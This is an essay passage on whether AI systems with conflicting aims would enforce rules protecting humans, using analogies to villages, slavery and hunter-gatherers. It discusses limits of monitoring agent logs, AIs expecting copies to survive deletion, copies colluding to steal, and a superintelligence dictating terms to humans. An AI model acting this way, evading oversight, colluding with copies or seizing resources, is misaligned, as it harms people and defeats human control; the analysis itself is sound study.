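AI agents usually leave records of what they do, so a breach may be easier to prove than in a village. But there may be too many records for people to check. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Navier–Stokes work. Humans would need AIs to do most of the reading, and would have to trust those AIs. If an AI's aims never show in its actions, they are as hard to detect as heresy is in a person, unless somebody learns to read them directly.

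People don't have to learn to fear pain, hunger or death. An AI would presumably fear a loss only if the loss interfered with something it wanted, and nobody can yet say with confidence what an AI would want. Most AIs today own nothing that a court could take. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that the threat of deletion may also do little to deter an AI that expects a copy to continue its work. Property rights would give an AI something to lose only if money could serve its aims.

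Among people, even the strongest have to sleep, and a few weaker people can usually overpower them together. A superintelligence might have no such weakness, and its greater power could let it dictate terms to humans without a war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, they would expect 93.1% from fighting and humans would expect 4.9%. Both sides could still gain from peace, but only if humans accepted less than 6.9%.

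Neighbours report a thief partly because they don't share in what he steals. Copies of an AI with a common goal would all gain from a theft by any one of them, so even a million copies might not police each other at all. Salib and Goldstein have a similar concern about coordination, and would deny AIs the right to copy themselves because AIs that could easily coordinate with their copies might no longer need to cooperate with humans. AIs with different goals are more like neighbours, though they could still agree to split what they steal.

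People can escape a cruel group by leaving it, but because they depend on others, a group can also punish them with exile. An AI can't simply walk away. If it copies itself to another computer, the original stays behind, and somebody has to run the copy. For now, companies decide whether to do that. Humans might also find it difficult to leave. Thompson's model works only if people can take their productive capacity across a border and a rival superintelligence will treat them better there.

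The hopeful argument depends most on who counts as a member of the protected group. Human law has expanded to protect foreigners, former slaves and even companies. It also excluded many human beings for centuries and did not protect the dodo from extinction. AIs might inherit a legal system that included humans and see no reason to change it. They might also adopt a rule that protected only AIs, which would be simple to apply because an AI could usually tell whether a property owner was human.

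Assadi thinks that AIs in mixed companies would have no particular reason to divide the world into AIs and humans. He warns that denying AIs rights could create this division, and points out that rebelling slaves have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett proposes legal freedom as an alternative to ever stricter control. The concern about denying AIs rights is reasonable, but it assumes that AIs would resent their position or at least unite because of it. People who rebelled against slavery had suffered under it and wanted to be free, and it is unclear whether AIs would have similar motives.

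### What an analogy can establish

Human history shows that people with conflicting aims can restrain one another through threats, and that the rules they enforce sometimes protect those who could not protect themselves. People have also enforced cruel rules against dissenters for generations. Selfishness or disagreement among AIs is therefore not enough to rule out either kind of rule.

But the ability to enforce rules does not determine what the rules will be. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who expected a successful hunter to hand over his kill to the group. They mocked and shunned hunters who refused, and occasionally murdered them. A modern court would punish anyone who took the meat without the hunter's consent. Both societies punish selfishness as they understand it, but they enforce opposite rules about property. Even if AIs were certain to punish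 one another, we still would not know whether they would punish an AI that robbed humans or one that defended them.

History can't give us a probability either, because the estimate depends on which cases we count. If we counted only weak people living under the same law as the strong, such as Assadi's example of an ice cream seller on a beach who has nothing to fear from Amazon, we would conclude that humans are quite safe. We would be far more pessimistic if we counted only first encounters between very unequal societies. AIs resemble the strong party in both kinds of case, because they learn from human writing and work in human companies but could eventually exceed human abilities by much more than Amazon exceeds those of an ice cream seller.

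Experiments with AIs could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could give property to human players and to agents from several developers, let one agent steal from a human or another agent, and let the other agents give up some of their own property to punish the thief. If the agents punished theft from humans as often as theft from AIs, even when the humans had nothing to offer them, the hopeful argument would become more plausible. The researchers could then have one agent warn the humans about a planned theft, and see whether the others punished it for the warning.
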